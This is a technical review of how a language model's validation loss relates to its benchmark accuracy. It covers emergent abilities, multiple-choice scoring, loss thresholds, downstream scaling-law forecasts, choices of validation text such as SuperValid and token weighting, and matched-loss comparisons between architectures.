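Suppose the correct answer to a question is ten tokens long, and a model samples each token from its predicted probabilities. Its chance of writing the whole answer correctly is the product of ten probabilities, which equals $e^{-10L}$ if $L$ is its average loss per token on that answer. Reducing the loss from 0.5 to 0.1 nats per token raises this chance from $e^{-5}$, about 0.7%, to $e^{-1}$, about 37%.

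| Loss per token on the answer | One-token answer | Ten-token answer | Fifty-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 14% | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 82% | 37% |

As its loss falls, the model's accuracy improves steadily on questions with one-token answers. If the answers are fifty tokens long, the loss could fall from 1.0 to 0.2 without the model getting any more questions right on a test of ordinary size. Accuracy could then rise from almost zero to 37% over the last 0.08 nats of the decline.

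Many evaluations take the model's most probable token at each step instead of sampling at random. The answer is then right only if the correct token ranks first at every position. The loss doesn't determine that rank, because a correct token with a probability of 0.4 can rank first or second.

Averaging over questions loses information too. On a two-question test, one model might have a total loss of 3 nats on each answer, and so get each right about 5% of the time. Another might have a loss of 0.1 nats on the first answer and 5.9 on the second, and get them right about 90% and 0.3% of the time. Both average 3 nats per answer, but the first model would score about 5% and the second about 45%. Validation loss is even less directly related to the score, because it averages over a whole corpus in which text resembling the test may be rare.

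Researchers dispute whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule produces the jump. The accuracy of the GPT-3 models on arithmetic problems rose abruptly with size, but the same models improved smoothly when scored by the number of tokens one would have to change to correct the answer.

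A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), objects that this alternative score measures the wrong thing. A model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 is only one token away from the correct 9724, but it is wrong by 7,000. The survey also points out that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claimed only a qualitative match between their mathematical model and the observed trends, without error bounds or statistical tests. The first objection is fair for arithmetic skill, since a near miss is no use to anyone who needs the right sum. But it doesn't change what the table above shows, which is that a jump in accuracy can't by itself show a jump in the model's probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

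### The probability of the wrong options

Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict for a different reason. The model doesn't have to write a long answer, but its score depends on whether it prefers the correct option to the others.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation from loss to accuracy one step at a time. It starts with the log-probability of the correct option, which is the answer loss with its sign reversed. Exponentiating gives a probability $p_{\text{correct}}$. The next step compares this with the probabilities of all the options on offer:

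$$\text{share of the correct option} = \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The question then counts as right if the correct option has the largest share, and as wrong otherwise.

They ran this calculation on a dozen benchmarks and five families of public models, with up to 13 billion parameters. For each question, they measured how closely the score at each step tracked the computing power used in training. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. Exponentiating did not change the rank correlations. Once the calculation included the wrong options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. The final step, scoring each answer as right or wrong, reduced the correlations further. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

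For example, suppose a model gives the correct option in a four-option question a probability of 0.4, for an answer loss of 0.92 nats. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly over the three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, the answer loss is the same but the model answers incorrectly.

As computing power grew, the probability of the wrong options usually rose along with that of the correct one, possibly because a better model gives more probability to any option that suits the topic and wording of the question. Because the wrong options also gain probability, accuracy can fail to rise even as answer loss falls, as with the Mamba models that stayed at chance on ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA.

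Schaeffer and colleagues found that, at any given probability for the correct option, the probabilities of the wrong options varied by many orders of magnitude. Averaging over thousands of questions doesn't remove the effect, because the shifts don't cancel as random errors would. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them was competing with the correct answer. The Brier score is smoother and adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, but it tracked computing power little or no better than the correct option's share of the probability did, because the wrong options had already entered the calculation. Predicting accuracy properly would require a trend for every wrong option of every question, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether anyone can fit such trends well enough to extrapolate them.

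### Models of different sizes on one curve

Validation loss still predicts accuracy well surprisingly often. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2023), argued that perplexity strongly predicts how well a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, whatever the model's size. Their evidence came from one model family, OPT, and a subset of BIG-bench.

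In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the idea more widely. They trained transformers with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on a mixture of English and Chinese text, up to 3 trillion tokens, and scored them on 12 tasks about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models with different amounts of data. When they plotted task scores against training loss, the points for different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model did about as well as a larger one that had reached the same loss sooner.

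On eight tasks, including trivia questions, reading comprehension and HellaSwag, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four they stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese set of exam questions called C-Eval, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du and colleagues write the pattern as

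$$\text{score above chance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is the threshold and $f$ rises as the loss falls. This accounts for abilities that seem to appear at a certain model size. If all models see the same amount of text and their loss follows $L = E + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, a model gets below the threshold once

$$N \geq N_0\,(\eta - E)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

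A smaller model trained on more data can be more accurate than a larger one. Du and colleagues cite LLaMA-13B, which was trained on more and better-filtered text than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and scored higher on MMLU, despite using less compute.

Du and colleagues also checked whether the thresholds came from the scoring rule. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct option stayed flat until the loss reached about the same point. The Brier score improved before then, but it remained no better than 0.75, which a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of a quarter. The Brier result is weak evidence because the score also depends on the wrong options. The flat probability of the correct option is harder to attribute to the scoring rule, and it suggests that at least some thresholds are more than an effect of counting right answers. The question format doesn't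 fully explain the thresholds either, since performance on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the results differ because exam questions are harder.

The shared loss threshold of 2.2 is less surprising than the paper says, because its four tests are of only two kinds. Two are exams, and the other two are the same mathematics problems in two languages. The value also depends on the paper's tokeniser and corpus, so a model trained on other text could have a different threshold.

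The published results for four LLaMA models, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, mostly fall on one curve as well. The exception was early in training, when the largest model did worse than smaller ones with the same loss. Du and colleagues suspect that smoothing in the published plots caused this, but couldn't check.

The single curve for repeated and paraphrased text, from July 2026, covers runs that repeated their text for dozens of passes. A separate model with 1.7 billion parameters, larger than any of the models being trained, wrote the paraphrases. Average accuracy on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, RACE and SQuAD rose along one curve as validation loss fell, and *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reports the same for each task separately. The points show no sign that the paraphrases brought in knowledge that raised task scores more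 than validation loss suggested.

The evidence is a set of plots, with no statistic for how closely the points follow the curves. For GSM8K, the trivia questions and a coding test, the plots show answer loss instead of accuracy because the models were too weak. They therefore can't show whether accuracy on mathematics and code would also follow one curve.

All the models in these studies were transformers. Du and colleagues say they did not consider mixture-of-experts models or non-transformers. Their result is good evidence that model size and training time hardly affect task accuracy at a given loss, but it doesn't show whether a different architecture would fall on the same curve.

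### Predicting the average error

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, turned the common curve into a formula and used it for forecasts. They trained 104 transformers, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on C4, RedPajama (a mixture of web pages and other sources) and RefinedWeb (filtered web pages). Some were heavily over-trained, with up to 640 tokens per parameter, where about 20 would have been the efficient choice. The default validation text was C4, and the models took 46 tasks. For their main results, Gadre and colleagues averaged the error rate over the 17 tasks on which at least one of their 154-million-parameter models had beaten chance by ten points. They fitted

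$$\text{Err}(L) = \varepsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error that a very weak model approaches, and $k$ and $\gamma$ determine how quickly errors fall as the loss does. The formula for exact answers is a special case. An answer of $\ell$ tokens gives an error of $1 - e^{-\ell L}$, so $\varepsilon$ and $k$ are both 1 and $\gamma$ is the length of the answer. The fitted values of $\gamma$ are around 0.7, lower than for even a one-token answer, which is why the average curve bends so gently.

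An earlier version of the paper, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), gives the constants. The last two columns below show the formula's results for two losses.

| Training corpus | $\varepsilon$ | $k$ | $\gamma$ | Error at a loss of 3.0 | Error at a loss of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.850 | 2.08 | 0.756 | 63% | 54% |
| RedPajama | 0.857 | 2.21 | 0.715 | 60% | 49% |
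| RefinedWeb | 0.865 | 2.21 | 0.707 | 60% | 49% |

In this range, lowering the loss by 0.1 nats reduces error by roughly two percentage points. Error also depends on the training corpus. At a loss of 2.5 on C4, a model trained on C4 has an error rate about five points higher than one trained on either of the other corpora. Training on C4 makes a model especially good at predicting C4, and some of that advantage doesn't carry over to the tasks. Gadre and colleagues therefore advise fitting a new curve for each training corpus and warn against using one validation loss to compare models trained on different data.

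The formula also gives a minimum error rate. For RedPajama, the estimated irreducible loss of 1.84 implies that 26% of answers would remain wrong however large the model became. That figure depends on how accurately the irreducible loss can be estimated from five small runs, and the Chinchilla refit is a reason to be careful with such estimates.

The formula was fitted to six models and then tested by predicting the error rates of the 6.9-billion-parameter models, each of which needed about 20 times as much computing power as those six combined. The prediction error below is relative to the true error rate.

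| Training corpus | Average of 17 tasks | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 79.6% | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 25.7% | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 82.0% | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% |

Predictions for some single tasks were off by a quarter or more, and the much smaller error of 0.05% on the RedPajama average was partly luck. The six models ranged from 11 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When Gadre and colleagues left out the largest one, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.6% on the RedPajama average and from 2.9% to 15.8% on the RefinedWeb average. The error on the C4 average hardly changed.

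Single-task forecasts were even more erratic. Leaving out the largest and most informative model improved 8 of the 12 single-task forecasts above. For HellaSwag with RefinedWeb, the error fell from 82% to 6.5%. A formula with three free constants fitted to only six points can change a lot when one point changes. The average is a more credible target. In other checks, the error was still under 3% when averaging over all 46 tasks, and the predicted ranking of the nine largest models had a correlation of 0.88 with the real one.

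Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also used average benchmark scores in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, and found that these had a nearly linear relationship with how well models compress text. Compression is equivalent to validation loss here, because a model's loss in bits per byte is the average number of bits an ideal encoder would need to store each byte of the text using that model's predictions. A model that compresses better therefore has a lower loss.

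### Eighteen tasks out of 46

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, by Lourie, Hu and Cho, went back to Gadre's data and looked at the 46 tasks one at a time. It sorted them by what happened to the score as validation loss fell:

| Behaviour | What happens as validation loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | The score follows a straight line once the loss has been transformed, for example by exponentiating it |
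| Inverse | The score gets worse |
| Non-monotonic | The score changes direction |
| Noisy | The score improves, but with a wide scatter |
| Trendless | The score shows no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | The score stays flat and then rises steeply, in an S-shape that is hard to extrapolate |

Only 18 tasks, or 39%, were predictable. The other 28 were spread over the remaining five groups.

The choice of validation text could also change how models trained on different data compared on a single task. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same curve when results were plotted against loss on C4. When results were plotted against loss on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 looked much better at the same loss. C4 contains very little code, so a model trained on it probably has to be strong in general before it predicts code moderately well,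 and it will then beat a model that reached the same loss by training on code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the models trained on RedPajama looked better at the same loss on C4 but worse at the same loss on code.

The paper then compared Gadre's results with those of a second project, *DataDecide*, by Magnusson and colleagues (2025), on the ten tasks they shared. To put both on the same axis, it measured the C4 loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints, covering five model sizes from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, five training corpora and eight points in training. Three tasks show how much the set-up mattered:

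- Commonsense QA was non-monotonic in Gadre's results and followed a clean curve in DataDecide's. Gadre's version of the test had fewer answer options.
- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in DataDecide's results but improved in Gadre's, whose models covered a wider range of losses.
- MMLU improved in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise differed a great deal.

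The two projects also differed in their prompts, in the number of worked examples they showed the model, and in whether the model chose between listed options or completed a sentence. These choices can change the curve for the same questions, so whether validation loss predicts MMLU accuracy can depend on how researchers run the test.

### How much weight the 39% can bear

The 39% is the share of tasks that followed one kind of formula in one set of models. Accuracy on the other 61% can still depend on loss. On breakthrough tasks it may do so very closely, since any test with long exact answers should produce a flat stretch followed by a rise. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* counts these tasks as failures because a forecaster who has seen only the flat part can't tell when the rise will come. That is a good reason if the aim is forecasting, but a weaker one if the question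 is whether two models with equal loss will perform equally well.

Many of Gadre's models were also too small for the tests. Only 17 of the 46 tasks passed the ten-point filter. On the other 29, none of the 154-million-parameter models scored clearly above chance. Scores near chance fluctuate regardless of the loss, so a task can look trendless or non-monotonic simply because no model has begun to learn it. This can't explain every case, because Commonsense QA passed the filter and was still non-monotonic.

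Fifteen of the 46 tests have fewer than 300 questions, and two have only 32. With 32 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which would hide an improvement of a few points. With HellaSwag's 10,042 questions, the standard error is about half a point. An early version of the test software also marked wrong answers as correct on SIQA, a set of questions about social situations. Gadre's team had used that version for at least some of its experiments, so Lourie, Hu and Cho left SIQA out of their analysis.

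These points make 39% a poor estimate of how many tasks would scale predictably in larger models with better tests. The paper limits its claim to current practice and allows that better measurement may solve some of the problems. The claim is right about current practice. Developers fit scaling laws to small models because large ones are expensive, so they routinely get near-chance scores and narrow ranges of loss. A developer who wants to predict accuracy on a particular task first has to check that it scales smoothly in that set-up.

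Average accuracy across tasks is easier to predict than accuracy on a single task, because random errors on different tests partly cancel, and so do the formula's own errors. This is how the C4 forecast could be wrong by 80% on HellaSwag but by only 0.14% on the average. Averaging also smooths out thresholds. If the scores on ten tasks each jump from 0 to 100%, the first at a loss of 3.0 nats, the second at 2.9, and so on down to 2.1, the average rises in a nearly straight line, by ten points for every 0.1 nats the loss falls, even though no single task improves gradually.

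Schaeffer and colleagues' warning about averages still applies, because it concerns averaging over the questions within one test. Including more questions makes a test's score more precise but does not make it follow the loss. Averaging over many different tests, however, can give a smooth curve even when most of the individual curves are irregular.

Averaging accuracy over many tasks gives a smoother trend, but it can hide differences between architectures. If a new design scored 20 points lower on one of 46 tasks and the same on the rest, the average would fall by less than half a point.

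## How the choice of validation text changes the answer

Like an average over many tasks, validation loss can hide a weakness in one area. When researchers hold out a random slice of the training mixture, each kind of text counts in proportion to its share of the mixture. If $w_d$ is the share of tokens from domain $d$ and $L_d$ is the model's loss on that domain, the validation loss is

$$L = \sum_d w_d L_d$$

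Tasks rarely draw on the domains in those proportions. A coding test depends mostly on how well a model handles code, even when little of the training text is code. The table gives invented losses for two models trained on a mixture of 90% web text and 10% code.

| | Loss on web text | Loss on code | Loss on a held-out slice | Loss with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.50 | 1.20 | 2.370 | 1.85 |
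| Model B | 2.48 | 1.30 | 2.362 | 1.89 |

Model B is clearly worse at code and only slightly better on web text, but it has the lower loss on the held-out slice because web text has nine times the weight of code in this mixture. An improvement on code must therefore be nine times as large as a worsening on web text to offset it.

How often each kind of token appears within a domain also affects the average loss. In a worked solution to a mathematics problem, many tokens are ordinary connecting words and only a few are the results of a calculation, but the average gives every token the same weight.

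The choice of validation text makes little difference when one model is much larger than another and predicts everything better. It matters more when the models are close, as they often are when a developer compares learning rates, data mixtures or architectures, because a change can then help in one domain and hurt in another. Lourie, Hu and Cho found reversals of this kind when they used web text and then code as the validation text.

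### Yandex's test of held-out loss

The Russian technology company Yandex ran into this problem while choosing the batch size and learning rate (the size of each parameter update) for a new mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. The Alice AI team describes the model in its technical report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026).

The team trained smaller models, with about 5 and 10 billion parameters, on 100 to 600 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and training length, they fitted the loss as a function of learning rate and batch size and took the minimum as the best setting. They then used a scaling law to extend these settings to larger runs. At first they measured the loss on held-out training documents, following Kaplan and colleagues.

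To check the prediction, the team compared two runs of 2 trillion tokens, one with the predicted batch size of 16 million tokens and one with half that and a recalculated learning rate. The mean benchmark score was 63.98% with the predicted batch size and 64.44% with the smaller one, which shouldn't have happened if the predicted size was close to the best one. With the smaller batch, ten benchmarks improved significantly, one got significantly worse and 48 showed no significant change. The team didn't correct for making 59 comparisons, but chance alone would produce only about three significant results at their 5% threshold, and they found eleven.

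The error could have come from the formula or the validation text. To find out which, the team ranked models by validation loss and by mean score on selected benchmarks, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

| Text used to measure the loss | Agreement with the benchmark ranking |
|---|---|
| Held-out training documents | 42% |
| Selected code | 94% |
| Selected benchmark data | 93% |
| Selected web documents | 87% |

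The 42% is hard to interpret because the team doesn't define agreement or say which models it ranked, or how many. If it is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, the held-out documents did slightly worse than guessing, which would give 50%. If it is a rank correlation, which is zero for unrelated rankings, it shows a weak positive relationship. A Kendall correlation of 0.42, for example, would mean the rankings agreed on 71% of pairs. On either reading, the selected texts did much better.

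Changing the validation text also changed the recommended settings. For a batch of 33 million tokens, the predicted best learning rate rose by about 60%, from $5.1 \times 10^{-4}$ to $8.2 \times 10^{-4}$. The new figure is an average over several of the best validation sets, because none was clearly better than the rest. Their predictions had a standard deviation of $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$, so the old prediction is only about 1.5 standard deviations below the new average. The best learning rate therefore remained very uncertain, even after selecting texts that agreed well with the benchmarks.

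In another experiment, the team kept the data and architecture fixed and trained one model with its baseline settings and another with the settings from the revised scaling laws, each on 2 trillion tokens. The new settings raised the overall average from 68.61% to 69.12%. Mathematics improved by 3.3 points, but programming fell by 1.3, even though the code validation set had the highest agreement. The team doesn't say that the baseline settings came from the old validation set, so this isn't a direct comparison of the two validation texts.

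### Selecting text for its agreement with benchmarks

The 94% figure is somewhat circular. The Alice AI team selected the code sets because loss on them agreed with programming benchmarks, then reported how well that loss agreed with benchmarks. They don't say whether they used different models or benchmarks for the second step.

Selecting a validation text for its agreement with benchmarks can produce high agreement by luck, especially with few models. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of those rankings match a given benchmark ranking on at least nine of the ten pairs. A validation text whose losses were unrelated to the benchmarks would therefore reach at least 90% agreement about one time in 24. A team that tried 50 such texts, each giving an independent ranking, would have an 88% chance of finding at least one that did. Selection did not inflate the 42%, because nobody picked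 the held-out documents for their agreement. The true gap between the texts is therefore probably smaller than the table shows, and how much smaller depends on how many texts and models the team tried.

The batch-size test doesn't have this problem, because it compared benchmark scores directly and used no selected text. It is better evidence that something was wrong with the original procedure, but it can't show that the validation text was the cause.

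A second kind of circularity would remain even with thousands of models. Validation loss is appealing partly because nobody designs it with particular tests in mind, so a lower loss accompanied by higher scores suggests that the model has improved more generally. Loss on benchmark data is closer to another way of scoring the benchmark. This does no harm if a developer cares about exactly those benchmarks and wants a smoother measure for choosing a learning rate. But agreement between this loss and the benchmark scores gives little reason to expect the model to do well on anything else.

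One remedy is to select the validation text using some models and benchmarks, then test it on others. For comparing architectures, the test models would have to include architectures not used to select the text, since a text that ranks transformers correctly might still misrank a state-space model.

### Writing validation text for the purpose

*SuperValid*, from researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group, uses language models to write validation text about the material a group of benchmarks covers. It sorts 16 benchmarks into six domains: knowledge, basic mathematics, intermediate mathematics, code generation, code completion and reasoning. For each domain, the text goes through four steps:

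1. A language model reads each benchmark question and lists up to six concepts needed to answer it.
2. A search tool finds passages about each concept in FineWeb, a large web corpus.
3. A second language model discards passages that aren't relevant.
4. The first model expands the remaining passages into new text, with explanations, questions and worked answers.

In the researchers' example, a question about a breathing-related sleep disorder leads to a web page about sleep apnoea, and then to new text about its causes and symptoms, with new questions about them. The full collection has 86,102 such texts.

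The researchers measured the loss of 14 open models on each domain's text and plotted the models' average benchmark scores against it. They then fitted an S-shaped curve,

$$f(L) = \gamma + \frac{1-\gamma}{1+e^{\alpha(L-\beta)}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the score from guessing, $\beta$ is the loss at which a model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. The mean squared error was $1.51 \times 10^{-3}$ on average, which corresponds to a typical error of about 3.9 percentage points.

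The method's success depends on more than how closely the validation text resembles the test. On the knowledge domain, benchmark questions with the correct answers filled in worked worst, with a typical error of 8.5 points, against 4.8 for the web passages alone and 2.6 for the full method. In another comparison, text built from all the intermediate mathematics benchmarks predicted scores, including those in other domains, better than text built from just one of them.

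The method still isn't independent of the test, as the researchers acknowledge, because the same 16 benchmarks supply both the concepts and the scores. Their instructions to the model also allow only multiple-choice questions, which is odd for a method meant to avoid the format of particular benchmarks. MMLU and the other two knowledge benchmarks all use multiple-choice questions.

The evidence that the method works across architectures is weak. The 14 models include ordinary transformers and mixture-of-experts transformers, but no state-space models or hybrids with recurrent layers. They also differ in size and training data, so the plot can't isolate the effect of architecture. The researchers don't describe fitting the curve to some of these models and predicting the rest. They also measured loss per token with each model's own tokeniser, although using bits per byte would have removed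 that difference between families.

In the first of two further experiments that changed the training more deliberately, the researchers trained three models with different architectures and data mixtures. The models fell on different curves under ordinary validation loss but much closer to a single curve under SuperValid loss. This is encouraging, but architecture and data changed together, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found that changing the data shifts such curves far more than changing the architecture does.

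In the second, they trained one model on 2 trillion tokens and increased the share of synthetic text halfway through. Ordinary validation loss jumped at the switch, so the earlier relationship between loss and scores no longer held. With SuperValid loss, the relationship barely changed. Since a language model wrote the SuperValid text, extra synthetic training data might have made that text easier to predict without making the model better at the tasks, but the curve shows little sign of this.

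### Giving some tokens more weight

Another approach keeps the text and changes how much each token counts. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, replaced the plain average with a weighted one,

$$C = -\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i} w_i \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $N_c$ is the number of characters in the text and $w_i$ is the weight of token $i$. If all the weights are 1, $C$ is simply the loss per character. An S-shaped curve again converts $C$ into a predicted score, with a separate set of weights for each benchmark.

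Ge and colleagues assigned the weights with a small language model, keeping its parameters fixed and training one added layer that outputs a number for each token. They alternated between fitting the S-shaped curve to benchmark scores and adjusting the layer to reduce the curve's errors. To compare models with different tokenisers, they spread each token's loss evenly over its characters and regrouped the characters into the tokens of one shared tokeniser.

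The validation text contained only 550 examples, mostly from the benchmarks themselves. Ge and colleagues learned the weights from small open models and tested them on larger ones, including Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B. The table shows their mean squared errors converted into typical errors in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Weighted tokens | Plain average over all tokens | Answer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
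| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| C-Eval | 6.1 | 16.3 | 18.9 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 5.8 | 16.4 | 19.2 |

Weighting reduced the error by well over half on five of the six benchmarks. On HellaSwag the plain average did slightly better than weighting, perhaps because choosing a plausible ending to a passage is close to ordinary text prediction. Answer loss did worst on every benchmark. Ge and colleagues think it is too sensitive to differences in training data, which would make it a poor way to compare model families even where it works within a single family.

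In a puzzle about people swapping coloured balls, the largest weights fell on tokens that a model could predict only by following the swaps. This is the expected result if the weights pick out reasoning, but it is one example chosen for illustration.

The circularity is more direct here than in SuperValid, because Ge and colleagues trained the token weights to reproduce benchmark scores. They fitted a weight for every token using a few dozen models, so a good fit proves little. The predictions for larger models are a real test, but all the models were transformers, and the larger ones came from families already in the training group. Different tokens might be difficult for a new architecture, and the learned weights would then emphasise the wrong ones.

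Weighting also can't supply information that the text lacks, so no set of weights will turn a validation text without chemistry into a direct measure of chemistry. Ge and colleagues found that more varied text gave better predictions. When SuperValid applied the weighting method to ordinary held-out text from its three training runs, the runs still did not fall on one curve. However, SuperValid learned the weights from only two of those runs, so the method had far less data to learn from than in the original study.

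### When training loss falls and scores get worse

The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), from Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes an 8.9-billion-parameter model that predicts both the next token and a compressed representation of the next group of four tokens. After the main stage of training, the researchers tried three versions of a shorter second stage, V1 to V3, each with different data. The final training loss was lowest for V3 and highest for V1, but V1 scored better than V3 on most tasks, including competition mathematics and HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

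Each version's loss was measured on its own training data, so these losses are weak evidence about held-out loss. A mixture with more repetitive or predictable text gives a lower loss even if the model learns nothing useful from it. The researchers suspect a mismatch between the training text and the tasks.

They then measured all three versions on the same held-out text, about 100 million tokens of answers written by a stronger model. They averaged the loss within each source, then across sources, so that large sources didn't dominate. They kept code, mathematics, science and logic separate.

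| | V1 | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on code answers | 0.733 | 0.750 | 0.760 |
| Loss on competition mathematics answers | 0.574 | 0.595 | 0.608 |
| HumanEval score | 45.6% | 42.2% | 40.0% |
| Competition mathematics score | 43.7% | 41.7% | 37.2% |
| HellaSwag score | 66.4% | 67.3% | 67.3% |

The ranking now matched the order on the code, mathematics, science and logic benchmarks. With only three versions, a random ranking would match one time in six, and the benchmarks all gave the same order, so they hardly count as separate confirmations. V2 and V3 did best on HellaSwag, so no single ranking could have been right for every task.

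The same report compares the new architecture with OLMo-3-7B, the transformer it builds on. Both trained on the same data, so their training losses are comparable. At the end of the first stage, the new model's loss was 0.091 nats lower and its average score 2.45 points higher. At the end of the second, its loss was 0.027 nats lower and its average score only 0.59 points higher, while its average on programming tasks was 0.65 points lower. Code made up about 10% of the second-stage data, and the researchers suggest that a better fit to the whole mixture can come with worse performance on a small part of it.

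Even loss on code didn't reliably predict which model would solve more programming problems. After the second stage, the new model had a lower loss than OLMo-3-7B on HumanEval's reference solutions (0.339 against 0.362 bits per byte) but solved fewer of the problems (45.6% against 49.3%). On MBPP, another programming test, it had a higher loss on the reference solutions but solved more of the problems. Some of this may be chance, since HumanEval has only 164 problems. However, a reference solution is only one of many programs that would pass the tests, so a model can be good at writing working programs without assigning a high probability to that one.

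## Controlled comparisons of architectures at similar loss

The NCP-ArchPreview experiment compared one new architecture with one transformer, which is too few to show whether architecture generally changes the relationship between loss and task scores. Several larger studies have trained many architectures on the same text with the same tokeniser, and their results include matched-loss comparisons between models that have different architectures but almost the same validation loss. If one of the two models does much worse on tasks, neither its loss nor its training text can be the reason.

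### Early evidence from transformer variants

By 2021 researchers had proposed many changes to the transformer, but few had been widely adopted. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested dozens of these changes to find out why.

Their baseline was an encoder-decoder transformer with 223 million parameters, in which one network, the encoder, reads the input and a second, the decoder, writes the output. They trained each variant on about 34 billion tokens of C4 to fill in removed stretches of text, and measured its loss on held-out C4. Then they fine-tuned it separately on three tasks: SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests; XSum, in which the model writes short summaries; and WebQuestions, a set of factual questions that the model has to answer from memory. They kept the training settings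 the same throughout, except for a few variants that needed a different optimiser.

Lower loss generally went with better scores. The rank correlation between the two was 0.87 for SuperGLUE, 0.80 for XSum and 0.69 for WebQuestions. Narang and colleagues had expected a stronger relationship. Even 0.87 is less reassuring than it looks, because the losses ranged from 1.76 to 2.39, and over so wide a range a model that predicts text badly will usually do badly at everything else too. Variants with nearly equal loss could still be far apart:

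| Variant | Loss | SuperGLUE | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent attention | 1.874 | 54.3 | 10.4 |
| Rezero with RMS Norm | 1.875 | 70.3 | 17.3 |
| Dynamic convolution | 2.047 | 58.3 | 12.7 |
| Universal Transformer | 2.053 | 70.1 | 14.1 |

Transparent attention adds weighted connections along the depth of the encoder. Rezero with RMS Norm changes the layers' initialisation and how they rescale their inputs. Dynamic convolution replaces attention with a weighted sum over nearby tokens, and the Universal Transformer applies the same layer repeatedly.

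Some of the differences in the study could be noise. Narang and colleagues repeated the first eighth of pre-training five times for each variant, and the baseline's loss varied by only about 0.005 nats, but they give just one fine-tuned score per task. Swapping the baseline's activation function (a simple nonlinear step inside each layer) for a similar one left the loss at 1.838 and raised SuperGLUE from 71.7 to 75.8, so a gap of four points may not mean much. Transparent attention's sixteen-point gap is harder to attribute to noise, and it fell behind on XSum as well. Faulty code is unlikely to be the cause, because the same variant did slightly better than the baseline when the researchers trained it from scratch to translate English into German.

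### A dozen architectures at several sizes

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, extended the comparison to many sizes. They trained over 100 models, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, covering about a dozen architectures. All the models were encoder-decoders, trained on C4 for the same number of steps with the same tokeniser. The researchers then fine-tuned each one on a mixture of GLUE (an older and easier relative of SuperGLUE), SuperGLUE and SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage. Five of the models in their main comparison ended pre-training with a loss of 1.61 or 1.62:

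| Model | Parameters | Loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Large | 738 million | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Evolved Transformer Large | 1.0 billion | 1.62 | 86.2 | 77.1 | 88.0 |
| Switch Transformer XL | 29.6 billion | 1.62 | 84.0 | 75.2 | 87.5 |
| Funnel Transformer XL | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 79.8 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer XL | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 65.7 |

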